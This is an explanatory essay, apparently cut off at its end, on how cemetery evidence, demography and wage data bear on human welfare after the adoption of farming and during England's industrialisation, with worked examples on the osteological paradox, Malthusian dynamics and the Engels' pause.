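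Suppose two villages have 100 children each, and 50 in each village catch the same disease. In the first village, 40 of them die before a lesion forms and 10 survive with one. In the second, where children are better fed, 10 die before a lesion forms and 40 survive with one. Each village eventually buries all 100 people in its cemetery, so an archaeologist will find lesions on 10% of the skeletons from the first village and 40% of those from the second. The second village would look four times as sick, even though its children were a quarter as likely to die of the disease.

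Selective mortality is a separate problem that can bias the figures in the other direction. People who die at a given age are frailer on average than those who survive it. Suppose 20% of living five-year-olds have a lesion, and they are twice as likely as the others to die that year. A third of the five-year-olds in the cemetery will then have lesions. A comparison between foragers and farmers would still be valid if this effect inflated both rates equally, but it may not.

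The teeth that Ash and colleagues examined probably show this effect. At Nitra, half of the permanent teeth from children had enamel defects, compared with 13% of those from adults. At Polgár the figures were 35% and 8%. The adults' teeth had also formed in childhood, so these figures compare children who died with children who grew up. However, the number of children is small, and at the other three cemeteries the difference could easily be due to chance.

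The last problem is that populations grow and shrink, which changes the mix of ages in a cemetery. For a population without migration:

deaths at age *a* this year = births *a* years ago × share of newborns who die at age *a*

Imagine a village where half of all newborns die in infancy and the other half die at 60. If there are 100 births every year, 50 infants and 50 old people die each year, and the mean age at death is 30. If births have instead grown by 1% a year for a long time and have just reached 100, there were only 55 births 60 years ago, so about 28 old people die this year, along with 50 infants. The mean age at death is then 21, nine years lower than with constant births, even though the chances of survival are the same. If births had fallen by 1% a year to reach 100, the mean would be 39.

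A fall in the average age at death in a cemetery can mean that people were dying younger, that they were having more children, or both. Populations grew after people adopted farming, so a lower average age is weak evidence of shorter lives. Anderson and colleagues note that age at death is very hard to estimate beyond about 40, and many studies put everyone over 50 or 60 into a single group. Some communities may also have buried infants elsewhere, which would make the average age at death look higher than it was.

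### Cohen's reply

Cohen thought the evidence was less ambiguous. He granted that a single cemetery could be misleading, but argued that a sicker population should usually have more lesions, and that this should be visible across many comparisons of foragers and farmers. In most of them, infections, porotic hyperostosis and enamel defects were more common among the farmers.

This argument is strong against chance but weaker against a bias that affects every comparison. If farming regularly helped sick children survive, perhaps because settled families could care for them better, lesion rates would rise in many places even if health had not worsened, and studying more cemeteries would not reveal the mistake.

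Cohen's better argument is that the paradox requires farmers to have survived illness better than foragers, and other evidence indicates the opposite. Studies of living foragers suggest that foragers usually had better nutrition and fewer background infections than farmers, so they should have been more likely to survive a new illness and form lesions. Mummies and preserved faeces also show that intestinal parasites became more common as groups grew larger, and this evidence doesn't depend on how bone reacts to disease. But Cohen acknowledged that constant moving may have been hard on sick foragers.

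Cohen replied that population growth would need to have been five to ten times faster than any plausible estimate to visibly affect the ages at death found in cemeteries. The village example supports him if growth was slow, since growth of 0.1% a year would lower the mean age at death only from 30 to 29. But growth in particular places can be much faster than the average over thousands of years, and a village cemetery may cover only a few generations.

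### Testing what lesions mean

Since 1992, researchers have compared the ages at death of people with and without lesions to find out whether those with lesions were frail or resilient. If lesions are a sign of frailty, people who have them should die younger. McFadden, Anderson and colleagues (2026) review this work in *From Optimism to Opportunity*. Among Ancestral Puebloans in the American Southwest, people with enamel defects on their canine teeth had a higher risk of death. But in medieval Ireland, children with more lesions had lived longer.

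The Irish result may be partly an artefact of the method. If the children who die in the two-village example do so at 5 and everyone else dies at 50, people with lesions in the first village live to 50, while those without live to 30 on average. The disease appears to add 20 years to people's lives, but only because anyone it killed in childhood died before a lesion could form.

Anderson and DeWitte (2025), in *Known unknowns and the osteological paradox*, demonstrated the same error by simulating 1,000 people who could form a lesion at any age up to ten. In one version, lesions had no effect on the risk of death, but a standard survival analysis still found that people with lesions lived longer. In another, people with lesions had twice the risk of death, and the analysis underestimated the danger in early life. The analysis gave the right answer once they left out everyone who had died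 at an age when lesions could still form. Leaving out the children also removes the error in the village example, because everyone who remains dies at 50.

Researchers can also separate lesions that were active at death from those that had healed. In medieval London, people with active new bone on their shins tended to die younger than their peers, while people with healed new bone tended to live longer. A study in the American Southwest similarly linked active holes in the skull to a higher risk of death. Because a healed lesion shows that the person recovered, a total that combines healed and active lesions is hard to interpret.

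But this distinction doesn't work everywhere. Schwalenberg examined the shins of 263 adults from the lower Illinois valley, some from 50 BCE to 400 CE and others from 400 to 900 CE. People with lesions lived longer than those without, whether the lesions were active or healed. Lesions were more common in the earlier group, which also lived longer. Lesion counts alone would therefore suggest that health improved as maize arrived, while the ages at death suggest that it got worse. Neither conclusion is secure. Faster population growth could have lowered the ages at death in the later group, and the earlier group already grew seed crops intensively, so they weren't simply foragers.

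*Reconciling “Stress” and “Health” in Physical Anthropology* (Reitsema and McIlvaine, 2014) describes a similar case in London, where Sharon DeWitte found more new bone on skeletons from after the Black Death than on those from before it. The plague had killed the frailest people and left a generally healthier population. Health seemed to have declined because the later skeletons had more lesions, but the later cemeteries also contained more old people, who had had more years to accumulate them.

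Researchers can also look for lesions in living people, whose health doctors can measure. Anderson and colleagues examined skull scans of 375 Tsimane adults, nearly all aged 40 or over. The Tsimane farm, hunt and fish in the Bolivian Amazon. The researchers found holes in the skull vault in 12% of the adults and in the eye sockets in 6%. Neither lesion was associated with anaemia in adulthood or with common respiratory infections. Holes in the vault didn't predict poor health on any of the study's measures.

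The results for eye-socket lesions were more suggestive. People with these lesions had fewer of some of the immune cells that fight new infections, but only seven of them had taken the detailed blood test, so this finding needs repeating. People with the lesions also had an estimated risk of tuberculosis 2.4 times as high as other people's, though the data were compatible with anything from a lower risk to one more than seven times as high. The study may also underestimate the harm, because it included only people who had survived to middle age, and nearly a quarter of Tsimane die in childhood.

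### How much survival could explain

McFadden and colleagues write that the paradox "has not been resolved". They call for many more simulations to find out which hidden differences matter most and when cemetery remains are reliable evidence of health. For the largest increases in lesions, though, simple arithmetic is already enough to work out how large a difference better survival would have to explain.

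At Dickson Mounds, there were 45 adults with tooth defects for every 55 without before farming, and 80 for every 20 afterwards. If farming did not make childhood illness more common, and the only change was that more sick children survived to adulthood with these defects, then a sick child's chance of growing up, relative to a healthy child's, would have to be almost five times as high among farmers as among foragers.

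For survival differences alone to explain why fewer forager adults had defects, sick forager children would need to have been only about a fifth as likely as healthy ones to reach adulthood, even if sick children in the farming community survived as well as healthy ones. At least 80% of children in both periods would also need to have been ill, since 80% of the adult farmers had defects. These illnesses alone would then have killed more than 60% of all forager children, far above the total childhood death rate of the Tsimane, who have little access to modern medicine.

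It is much more likely that growth-disrupting illness or hunger became more common at Dickson Mounds. The sample is small, so the true increase in lesions could be smaller than the measured one. Better survival could explain part of the increase, but it is hard to see how it could explain all of it. More illness doesn't prove that more children died.

The same reasoning is less useful when the increase is small, because a modest improvement in survival could produce the whole increase. It also works better for enamel defects than for other lesions, because enamel defects form only in childhood and never heal, whereas new bone can appear at any age and skull lesions may fade. Among lesions, enamel defects are therefore the best evidence that some early farmers had harder childhoods than the foragers before them. Rates of porotic hyperostosis are much weaker evidence, because these vault lesions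 revealed little about the health of living Tsimane.

### Leisure, fear, status and happiness

Even a perfect record of lesions would miss a lot of illness. Influenza and pneumonia can kill without marking the skeleton. People with similar physical conditions can also feel very different. Reitsema and McIlvaine describe research by Barbara Piperata and colleagues on anaemia in living people. On average, anaemia was associated with how healthy people felt and how much they could work, but both varied a lot among people with anaemia and among people without it.

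Bones can show that someone did heavy work, but not how many hours they had left for rest or company. Among the Agta of the Philippines, who both forage and farm, people who spend more time farming have less sedentary leisure, according to *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health*. Children in farming societies also generally start work earlier than children in foraging societies. If early farmers also had less leisure and started work younger, they could have lost much of what they enjoyed without any increase in lesions.

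Fear is just as hard to infer from archaeological evidence. A healed fracture may show that someone was attacked, but not how many neighbours feared being next. Stored grain could have made a family worry less about the winter or more about thieves.

Archaeologists can learn something about status from graves and bone chemistry. At Çayönü, for example, diet differed between men and women and between people with different kinds of burial. But the remains can't show whether people resented these differences or thought them natural, or how happy anyone was. A farmer who had bad teeth and a hungry childhood but was glad of a large family and a permanent home might have been happier than a tall forager with perfect enamel who spent years grieving for dead children.

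## Population growth after farming and its cost to individuals

Early farming populations grew, even though farmers may have been less healthy than foragers. Births rose as people took up farming, and deaths rose some time later, a change archaeologists call the Neolithic demographic transition. The extra births may help explain the poor health, because they left more people living close together and sharing the same land.

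### How cemeteries reveal births

Nobody recorded births in prehistory, but graves contain indirect evidence of them, because the cemetery of a growing population contains more young people relative to old ones. Researchers measure this with a ratio:

juvenile share = skeletons aged 5 to 19 ÷ all skeletons aged 5 or over

They leave out children under five, whose remains are often missing from cemeteries.

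Suppose 1,000 children reach the age of five each year, and 200 of them die at about 12 and the other 800 at about 45. The juvenile share of burials is 20%. If births have instead been growing by 1% a year, the people dying at 45 were born 33 years before those dying at 12, when there were 28% fewer births. There are then only about 576 older people buried for every 200 young people, and the juvenile share is 26%.

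In *Explaining the Neolithic Demographic Transition*, Bocquet-Appel (2008) looked for such a rise in 133 cemeteries across the northern hemisphere. Farming reached different regions at different times, so he dated each cemetery relative to the arrival of farming nearby. He then used the juvenile share to estimate births and survival.

| | When farming arrived | A thousand years later |
|---|---|---|
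| Juvenile share | 20% | 30% |
| Births per woman | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Life expectancy at birth | 24.8 years | 18.3 years |
| Girls who live to the average age of childbearing | 39% | 29% |

Elsewhere in the same chapter, he gives 6.8 births per woman for the later date. He reports in *The agricultural demographic transition during and after the agriculture inventions* that his later work draws on about 200 cemeteries. *When the world's population took off* again puts the increase at two births per woman.

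The increase was much smaller when Bocquet-Appel grouped cemeteries by way of life and ignored their dates. The juvenile share was then 22% for mobile foragers and 25% for farmers.

The survival figures are less direct than the birth figures. In a population with no growth and no migration,

life expectancy at birth = 1 ÷ births per person per year

Bocquet-Appel inferred from births that people were dying younger at the start of farming; he did not observe it directly. He assumed that the population was hardly growing, in which case life expectancy at birth is roughly 1 divided by the birth rate. His birth rate of 40.3 per 1,000 people a year gives 1 ÷ 0.0403, or about 24.8 years.

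That assumption is reasonable over a thousand years. His lower estimate for the later period is about 53 births per 1,000 people. If deaths had stayed at 40 per 1,000, the population would have doubled every 54 years and multiplied more than 300,000 times in a millennium. It grew far less than that, so deaths must have risen almost as much as births. The weak point is the birth estimate, which is subject to the limits of cemetery samples.

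### Growth and collapse

The share of juveniles in cemeteries could also have risen without any increase in births if new diseases killed more teenagers. But the population would then have shrunk, so separate evidence of population size helps distinguish between the two explanations.

Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014), in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, compared 101 cemeteries with 8,023 radiocarbon dates from 24 regions of Europe. Radiocarbon dating gives the age of charcoal, bone and other remains, and larger populations leave more of them behind. The researchers merged dates from the same phase of a site so that one heavily studied village would not count as dozens. They also gave each farming site two to eight times the weight of a forager site, because farmers lived in larger settlements.

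The curves for the dates and the cemeteries had a correlation of 0.88. This is weaker support than it sounds, because both curves were smoothed, and two smooth curves that rise after the same event will nearly always correlate strongly. But the median juvenile share also rose from 16% among foragers to 27% among farmers, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

On average, the population grew by 0.17% a year for 420 years after farming arrived, enough to double it. It then fell by about a fifth over the next 840 years. Downey and colleagues call these declines "catastrophic". That seems too strong for the average, since a loss of 0.02% a year would have been too slow for anyone alive at the time to notice. But the fall was much larger in some regions. In Britain, it approached the 30% to 60% that historians estimate for the Black Death.

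Porčić, Blagojević and Stefanović (2016), in *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans*, found a similar rise in Serbia after farming arrived around 6200 BCE, and a fall around 5400 BCE. They used only 72 dates from 21 sites. They also found an earlier peak around 6000 BCE, but think this peak may reflect archaeologists' interest in dating the first farms.

The cause of the declines is uncertain. Earlier work by some of Downey's team found little connection with climate. Disease, exhausted soil and dependence on a few crops are possible causes, and some people may have moved away.

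### Why births rose and deaths followed

A breastfeeding mother usually doesn't become fertile again until she has spent several months taking in more energy than she uses. Bocquet-Appel argues that settled farming shortened this wait because women ate more energy-rich food, such as wheat and lentils, and no longer had to carry small children over long distances. *Impact of energy availability and physical activity on variation in fertility* supports the general idea, reporting that births often increase when labour-saving technology improves women's energy balance.

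Bocquet-Appel tested his explanation on 172 Native American peoples of western North America, using descriptions of how they lived when Europeans first arrived. Population was denser where people moved around less and where more of their food came from farming. He had no data on births, so he used population density instead. This is a serious weakness, because crops let more people live on the same land even if each woman has no more children than before.

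The Nunamiut of northern Alaska are a more direct example. They gave up their mobile life between 1950 and 1965, and births rose very quickly within a generation. They didn't grow crops, but they ate more imported cereals. Settling down and eating starchy food may therefore be enough to raise fertility without farming, though much else was changing in Alaska at the time.

Deaths probably rose most among children under five. Bocquet-Appel suggests that the causes were dirty drinking water, a lack of latrines, shorter breastfeeding and diseases from farm animals. He acknowledges that the role of infectious disease is "still mainly hypothetical".

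His estimates imply a heavy burden on parents. When farming began, a woman had 5.2 children, of whom about two lived to the average age of childbearing and three did not. A thousand years later, a woman had 7.2 children, of whom about two lived that long and five did not. If this is right, the typical mother gave birth to two more children and lost two more to raise about the same number to adulthood. The extra survivors who made the population grow are too few to show up in these rounded figures.

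### The Agta

Researchers can observe some of these changes today among the Agta of the Philippines. About 1,000 Agta live in Palanan, on the island of Luzon. Some live in mobile camps and depend mostly on fishing, hunting and gathering, while others live in camps with permanent houses and do more farm work.

Page, Dyble and colleagues (2025), in *Demography of grandmothering*, report 7.7 births per woman among settled mothers and 6.6 among mobile mothers. They also give 7.7 as the average for the whole population, but the average should lie between the two groups, so one of the three figures is probably a mistake. The direction of the difference is more certain than its size, and it fits a comparison of many societies, *Women’s subsistence strategies predict fertility across cultures, but context matters*. In that study, women who did more farm work tended to have more children, though the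 link was weak in several farming societies.

Page and colleagues put mortality among Agta children at 19% in the first year of life, 13.9% between ages one and five, and 6% between five and 15, so more than a third die before they are 15.

High fertility can hide a large increase in child deaths. If a third of children die, a mother with 6.6 children raises 4.4 of them. A mother with 7.7 children raises the same number even if 43% die. Earlier fieldwork among the Agta found a similar trade-off, in which settled mothers lost more of their children but still ended up with more living ones. Settled people also had more intestinal worms and more signs of viral infection, even though they were more likely to get medical treatment when they fell ill. Settling improved reproductive success as biologists measure it, but it was not an improvement for the children who died or for their parents.

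Settled life also seems to have left people with less free time. Dyble, Thorley and colleagues visited ten camps for *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time* and recorded what everyone was doing four times a day. Adults spent about a third of daylight hours at leisure. The share of work outside camp that wasn't foraging, most of it farm labour, ranged from none to 80%. The fitted trend implies that leisure falls by about 15 percentage points of daylight time across that range, but with only ten camps, the true fall could be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points. The University of Cambridge's *Farmers have less leisure time than hunter-gatherers, study suggests* (2019) estimates that farmers work around ten more hours a week.

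Women accounted for most of the change. Their leisure fell by about 22 points across the same range, while the fall for men was small enough that it could be due to chance. This difference between men and women may not be typical. *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society* compares many societies. In that comparison, a shift to fully commercial work is associated with a rise in men's hours from about 45 to 55 a week, while women work nearly 55 hours either way.

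The Agta are imperfect evidence about prehistory. They trade about half the meat and fish they catch, mostly for rice, and get roughly two and a half to three and a half times as many calories in return. Prehistoric foragers had no rice farmers to trade with, so they may have had to work longer than the Agta do for the same food. But rice in flooded fields yields much more than early wheat or barley did, so the first farmers may have had even less leisure than farming Agta. Also, most Agta who farm work on other people's land, and the government has pressed them to settle. *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health* warns against treating any single living population as representative of the past.

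The camps could also differ for reasons unrelated to farming. For example, families who are already ill or short of food may choose to live near a town. The Agta are therefore better evidence that births, child deaths and work can all rise together than of how much each rose 8,000 years ago.

### The Malthusian mechanism

In 1798 the English economist Thomas Malthus argued that population growth tends to use up any increase in food. The process has four steps:

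1. A new crop doubles the food that a valley produces, so each person has twice as much.
2. Better-fed women have more children and fewer people die, so the population grows.
3. The valley stays the same size, so each person's share of the food shrinks.
4. Growth stops when food per person is so low that births only just replace deaths.

A population growing at 1% a year doubles in about 70 years. If a new crop doubles food output, the first generation eats well, but its great-grandchildren have no more food per person than people had before. The gain lasts longer when the population grows more slowly. At the 0.17% a year that Downey and colleagues estimate, doubling takes about 400 years. Digital workers can be copied, so they could double in number far faster than any human population.

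A made-up example shows where the process ends. Let "food" be the amount per person, with 1 as the foragers' standard, and suppose that each year

births per 1,000 people = 40 + 4 × (food − 1)

deaths per 1,000 people = 40 − 6 × (food − 1)

When food per person doubles to 2, there are 44 births and 34 deaths per 1,000 people, so the population grows by 1% a year. As it grows, food per person falls and growth slows, until births and deaths are equal again at 1. If food per person drops below 1, deaths exceed births until it returns to 1. The valley ends up with twice as many people, each with the same amount of food as their ancestors had.

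The Malthusian mechanism alone therefore can't explain why farmers would be worse off than foragers. They would be worse off only if farming also changed the number of births or deaths at a given level of food, or made life worse in some other way. The table shows the long-run outcome if the valley starts with 100 people and its food supply doubles.

| What else farming changes | People | Food per person | Births and deaths per 1,000 | Life expectancy |
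|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 1.0 | 40 | 25.0 years |
| 5 more births per 1,000 at any level of food | 400 | 0.5 | 43 | 23.3 years |
| 5 more deaths per 1,000 at any level of food | 133 | 1.5 | 42 | 23.8 years |
| Both | 200 | 1.0 | 45 | 22.2 years |

Extra births make people hungrier. Farming probably had this effect, because settled women could conceive sooner on the same diet and because children who could weed and herd were less of a burden on their parents. Disease, by contrast, shortens lives but leaves more food for each survivor.

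Bocquet-Appel thinks births and deaths both rose after farming began. If so, farmers could have had as much food as foragers and still died younger, and they may have been shorter more because of infection than hunger. Assuming food was all that people produced, even GDP per person would not have fallen, but a record of child deaths would have shown the harm.

Dependence on a single crop may have left early farmers short of essential nutrients, which can harm people even if they eat as many calories as before. According to *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, farming also increased the risk of famine.

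Storable crops were also easier for other people to take. It is hard to tax people who eat wild plants the day they pick them, but grain ripens at a known time and sits in a store for months. Suppose a ruler takes a fifth of the valley's food. People at first fall below their old standard of living, so deaths exceed births. In the strict Malthusian model, a steady tax of this size eventually shrinks the population by a fifth, at which point each remaining person keeps as much food as before.

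But people may go hungry for generations before that happens. A ruler who takes more after bad harvests, or demands labour as well as grain, can also make lives worse for much longer. Taxes are unlikely to explain the earliest declines in health, because the first states came thousands of years after the first farms, but raiders and powerful neighbours could have seized grain much sooner.

### Why people took up farming and stayed with it

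Early farming seems to have been a harder way to get food than foraging. In *The cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, Bowles (2011) estimated from calories produced per hour of work that foragers were about 50% more productive than early farmers. A farmer would have needed nine hours to get what a forager got in six. Associated Press (2011) reports a slightly larger gap, with farming producing about three-fifths as much food per hour as foraging, which would mean ten hours.

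Bowles based these estimates on archaeological evidence and on data on more recent foragers and on farmers who used hand tools and had plenty of land. Recent people may be poor substitutes for the first farmers and foragers, so the exact ratio is uncertain. But his method avoids a problem with evidence from skeletons. As he explains in New Scientist (2011), early farmers could have been unhealthy because they lived close to each other and to their animals, even if farming had been a more efficient way to get food.

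If Bowles is right, the first farmers may never have had the good years in the Malthusian example. Farming produced more food per hectare, but not per hour of work. Births could still have risen, because women who stayed in one place used less energy and had a steadier supply of food.

Bowles thinks farming's early success probably owed more to its "social, military, and demographic advantages". Stored food could also carry a family through winter. KUNC's *Why Humans Took Up Farming* (2013) describes structures in Jordan where people kept extra grain 11,000 to 12,000 years ago. It also reports Bowles's later theory that private property was part of farming's appeal. A family has little reason to spend months tending a field if anyone can eat the crop, and a settled family can more easily keep and defend what it has grown.

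People could also take up farming gradually. A forager could plant a little barley as insurance against a bad year and keep hunting. Her children might plant a little more. Each step could make sense to the person taking it, even if nobody would have chosen the final result.

By the time farming had made people much worse off, there were too many of them to return to foraging. Suppose a valley can feed 30 foragers or 300 farmers. Once 300 people live there, foraging can feed only 30 of them. A farmer might get more food per hour by foraging, but only if most of her neighbours kept farming. Having fewer children would reduce the population more slowly, but a family that did this would bear the whole loss of helpers itself, while most of the benefit of less crowded land would go to others. A village that limited its births might also lose its fields to a larger one.

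The change was also too slow for people to notice. At 0.17% a year, a population grows by about 4% in 25 years.

Going back to foraging was possible in some places. Agta households often move between camps, and people in some camps do almost no farm work. They can do this because they still have forests and rivers to live from and neighbours who will sell them rice, both of which farmers in a crowded valley lacked.

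### Total and average welfare

Karnofsky cites estimates that world population grew from about 4 million to about 10 million between 10,000 and 7000 BCE. Philosophers disagree about whether a decline in the typical person's quality of life over that period would mean that the world got worse too.

On the total view, one population is better than another if the sum of its members' welfare is higher. Welfare is measured from a zero point, a life that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. Suppose a population grows from 4 million to 10 million. These figures count people alive at one time, so they already allow for shorter lives. Total welfare would then fall only if average welfare in any given year dropped by more than 60%. Losing a few centimetres of height or ten hours of leisure a week doesn't seem nearly that bad, though the deaths of so many children might bring the loss closer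 to 60%.

On the average view, only welfare per person counts, so any fall in the average makes the world worse, however many people are alive. This fits the common feeling that a society should make people happy and has no duty to make more of them. Strangely, though, if everyone were in such pain that they would be better off never having lived, adding a million people in slightly less pain would be an improvement, because it would raise the average.

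The best-known objection to the total view comes from Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Ten million people with excellent lives, each at 100 on some scale of welfare, have a total welfare of 1 billion. Two billion people at 1, with lives only just worth living, have a total of 2 billion, so their world is better on the total view. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Some philosophers accept it, arguing that people have poor intuitions about very large numbers, or that a life just above zero is better than it sounds.

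The conclusion is hard to avoid just by dropping the total view. Adding 100 people at welfare level 4 to a population of 100 at level 10 doesn't seem to make things worse if the new people are glad to be alive and take nothing from anyone. Moving all 200 to level 8 then seems better, because it raises both the total and the average and makes everyone equal. It follows that 200 people at level 8 are better than 100 at level 10. Repeating these steps leads to the conclusion that a huge population with lives barely worth living is better still. To reject this, one has to say that adding happy people can make a world worse, that the more equal world isn't better, or that "better than" doesn't carry over from one step to the next.

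On the available evidence, early farming was not a case of the repugnant conclusion. Malthusian population growth stops when births equal deaths, and lives at that point need not be barely worth living. The Agta lose more than a third of their children, but they spend a third of the day resting, playing and talking with friends.

Most farmers in 6000 BCE would never have been born if their ancestors had kept foraging, because different people would have met and had different children. If their lives were worth living, it is hard to say that farming harmed them, even if they were less healthy than foragers had been. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It doesn't apply to foragers who were already alive when farmers arrived. Downey and colleagues found that the number of dated forager sites in Europe fell sharply after farmers arrived. Some foragers probably took up farming themselves,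 but any who lost their land to farmers were worse off than they would otherwise have been, however many people later lived on it.

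## England during industrialisation

England began to industrialise around 1760, when manufacturers adopted machines for spinning cotton, new ways of making iron and, more slowly, steam engines. Historians have much better evidence about the people of this period than about early farmers, including wage records, parish registers and, from 1837, official death records. The German writer Friedrich Engels, who knew Manchester well, wrote in 1845 that industrialists "grow rich on the misery of the mass of wage earners". Historians still disagree about how far he was right.

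### The Engels' pause

Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. His yearly growth rates show that real wages stagnated mainly between 1800 and 1830.

| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
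|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% a year | 0.39% a year |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% a year | 0.00% a year |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% a year | 0.86% a year |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% a year | 1.61% a year |

By his figures, the labour share fell from about 60% of national income in the late 18th century to about 50% in the mid-19th, and recovered by 1900. The profit share more than doubled, from 20% to over 40%. The yearly return on capital rose from about 10% to more than 20%.

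Allen's explanation is that Britain was short of capital. The new inventions let each worker produce more, but they required machines, buildings and housing in the growing towns. Employers couldn't easily substitute labour for capital. He estimates an elasticity of substitution of about 0.2 in 1810, which means that if labour became 10% more expensive relative to capital, employers would use only about 2% more capital per worker. Because capital was scarce and hard to replace, its owners could earn high returns.

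Those high returns eventually ended the shortage of capital, because capitalists saved about 20% of their profits while workers on average saved nothing. If profits rise from 20% to 40% of national income, saving out of profits rises from about 4% of national income to 8%. Investment grew from about 6% of output in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. By the middle of the nineteenth century there was enough capital for the new technology, and wages began to rise along with output.

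Allen built a mathematical model of this process and ran it under different conditions. Without faster technical progress, neither output per worker nor inequality rose. Without population growth, the pause in wage growth nearly disappeared, because the country no longer had to equip and house so many new workers. But Britain's population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising, so population growth can't be the whole explanation.

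Allen's model correctly predicts when wages began to catch up, which is evidence for the model. It is weaker evidence that labour's share of income fell, because Allen set the model up to match a share of 68% in 1770 and 58% in 1860. The model's explanation of the fall therefore depends on the share having actually fallen.

### Prices and days of work

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, argues that labour's share of national income didn't fall. He first corrects Allen's figures, which are the best known. By Allen's own method, output per worker grew by 39%, not 46%, and newer data give almost the same result. There are at least four estimates for wages.

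| Growth from 1780 to 1840 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, corrected by Crafts | 39% |
| Real wage, Charles Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wage, Feinstein's pay data with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Real wage, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wage, Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

Clark's figures show workers doing better than the economy as a whole. Allen replies that parts of Clark's price index are worse than the one it replaces, and that even Clark's wage series shows a pause, though a milder one. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the two optimistic series, so he keeps Allen's wages and looks at prices instead.

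He argues that workers mostly bought things other than what they made. Suppose each worker makes 10 rolls of cloth a year, a roll sells for the price of one sack of flour, and workers receive 60% of the proceeds. Each worker can then buy 6 sacks. Machines raise output to 14 rolls, but the price of a roll falls to 0.8 sacks. The cloth now sells for the price of 11.2 sacks, so each worker can buy 6.7. Output per worker has risen by 40% but workers' buying power has risen by only 12%, even though their share of income has not changed.

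Britain's export prices fell so far relative to its import prices between 1801 and 1840 that the country had to export about 80% more to pay for the same imports. Much of the benefit of cheap cotton therefore went to foreign customers. When Crafts measures wages and output with the same prices, labour's share of income rises slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860. Profits also grew as a share of income, while landowners' share fell.

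This is the better way to calculate the labour share, and it weakens the claim that capitalists took what workers lost, but workers' buying power still grew by less than half as much as output per worker between 1780 and 1840. Crafts thinks even this was a good result, because population growth had sped up from 0.36% a year before 1770 to 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820. He estimates that the additional people would have cut real wages by about 25% under the Malthusian conditions of earlier centuries.

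Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, question the wage data. Most historians start with a day's pay and assume that people worked 250 days a year. Humphries and Weisdorf instead collected records of 6,800 payments to men hired by the year. They reason that day labourers must have earned about as much over a year as these men did, because otherwise workers would have switched to the better-paid kind of work. If a man hired by the year earned 600 shillings and a day labourer earned 2 shillings a day, the labourer must have worked 300 days. By this method, the working year grew from under 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during industrialisation.

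The method assumes that labourers could find work whenever they wanted it. Men who failed to get a yearly contract may have spent weeks without work, so the series could describe the luckier workers. Board and lodging made up much of the pay of men hired by the year, and the method values them using a standard basket of goods instead of what each man received.

Even if the higher income estimates are right, they overstate the gain in welfare, because part of the increase came from working more days. Some workers may have worked more to buy new goods such as tea and sugar, and others because they had more children to feed.

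### Deaths in town and country

Stevenson's description of the early Industrial Revolution as "A Half Century of Harm" fits wages better than health. Davenport (2020), in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, finds that life expectancy in England rose between about 1760 and 1820, even though towns were growing fast. Protection against smallpox was one reason. By 1850 infant mortality in Liverpool and Manchester was no higher than it had been in small market towns a century earlier.

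Life expectancy had been improving, but it changed little between 1820 and the 1870s. Towns were still much deadlier than the countryside. Around 1840, 35 of every 1,000 people died each year in the built-up parts of the Manchester district, compared with 21 in its rural parts.

| Life expectancy at birth, in years | 1838–44 | 1851–60 | 1861–70 | 1891–1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liverpool | 27 | 27 | 25 | 30 |
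| Manchester | 28 | 30 | 29 | 36 |
| Birmingham | 36 | 35 | 35 | 38 |
| Bristol | 33 | 35 | 36 | 43 |
| Average of seven large towns | 33 | 33 | 33 | 39 |

Migration alone could hold down the national average. Suppose life expectancy is 42 in the countryside and 32 in towns. If the share of people in towns grows from 30% to 50%, national life expectancy falls from 39 to 37, even though no place has become less healthy. The people who moved and their children still faced a greater risk of death.

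It is harder to establish whether the towns themselves became deadlier. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney argued in 1998 that they did, and put life expectancy in the largest towns at only 29 or 30 in the 1830s and 1840s. Davenport points out that their figure for the 1830s came entirely from Glasgow, and their figures for the 1840s from Liverpool in a single year and the most built-up parts of Manchester. Her own averages don't show a crisis that eased in the 1850s. But she has no figures for large English towns before 1838, so she can't rule out an earlier fall in life expectancy.

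There is better evidence that death rates rose among young children, and not only in towns. Davenport compares eight villages and small towns in 1825–37 with the districts around them in 1838–44. Out of every 1,000 children who reached their first birthday, an average of 76 died before their fifth in the earlier period and 96 in the later one. In Morchard Bishop, a remote farming parish in Devon, the figure was 48, and in the district around it a few years later it was 86. Death rates at these ages also rose in rural Sweden, and in Stockholm, which was hardly growing.

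Davenport thinks a more dangerous form of scarlet fever was partly responsible. Szreter and Mooney (2020), in *Scarlet Fever and nineteenth-century mortality trends. A Reply to Romola Davenport*, object that the disease did most of its damage in the 1850s and later, at least ten years too late to explain the extra deaths. Scarlet fever seems to have caused some of them, but not all. It caused about 7% of deaths at ages one to four in Manchester between 1830 and 1844, and about 13% in England and Wales in the 1850s. Even if it had killed nobody before 1838, those shares would account for only 7 to 13 of the 20 extra deaths per 1,000 in Davenport's eight places.

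### The heights of soldiers

Army records seem to show that the average height of British men stopped rising, or fell, early in industrialisation. Historians have taken this as a sign of worse food and more disease in childhood, as archaeologists do with early farmers. Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz (2017), in *Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle*, suspect that the records instead reflect a change in who joined the army.

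British soldiers were volunteers, so the average height in army records could fall even if nobody in the country was any shorter. Suppose half of all men are 175 cm tall and half are 165 cm, and recruits are an even mix, averaging 170 cm. Taller men tend to be healthier and more productive, so when civilian wages rise they have more to lose by enlisting. If only a quarter of recruits now come from the taller group, the average recruit's height falls by 2.5 cm, to 167.5 cm.

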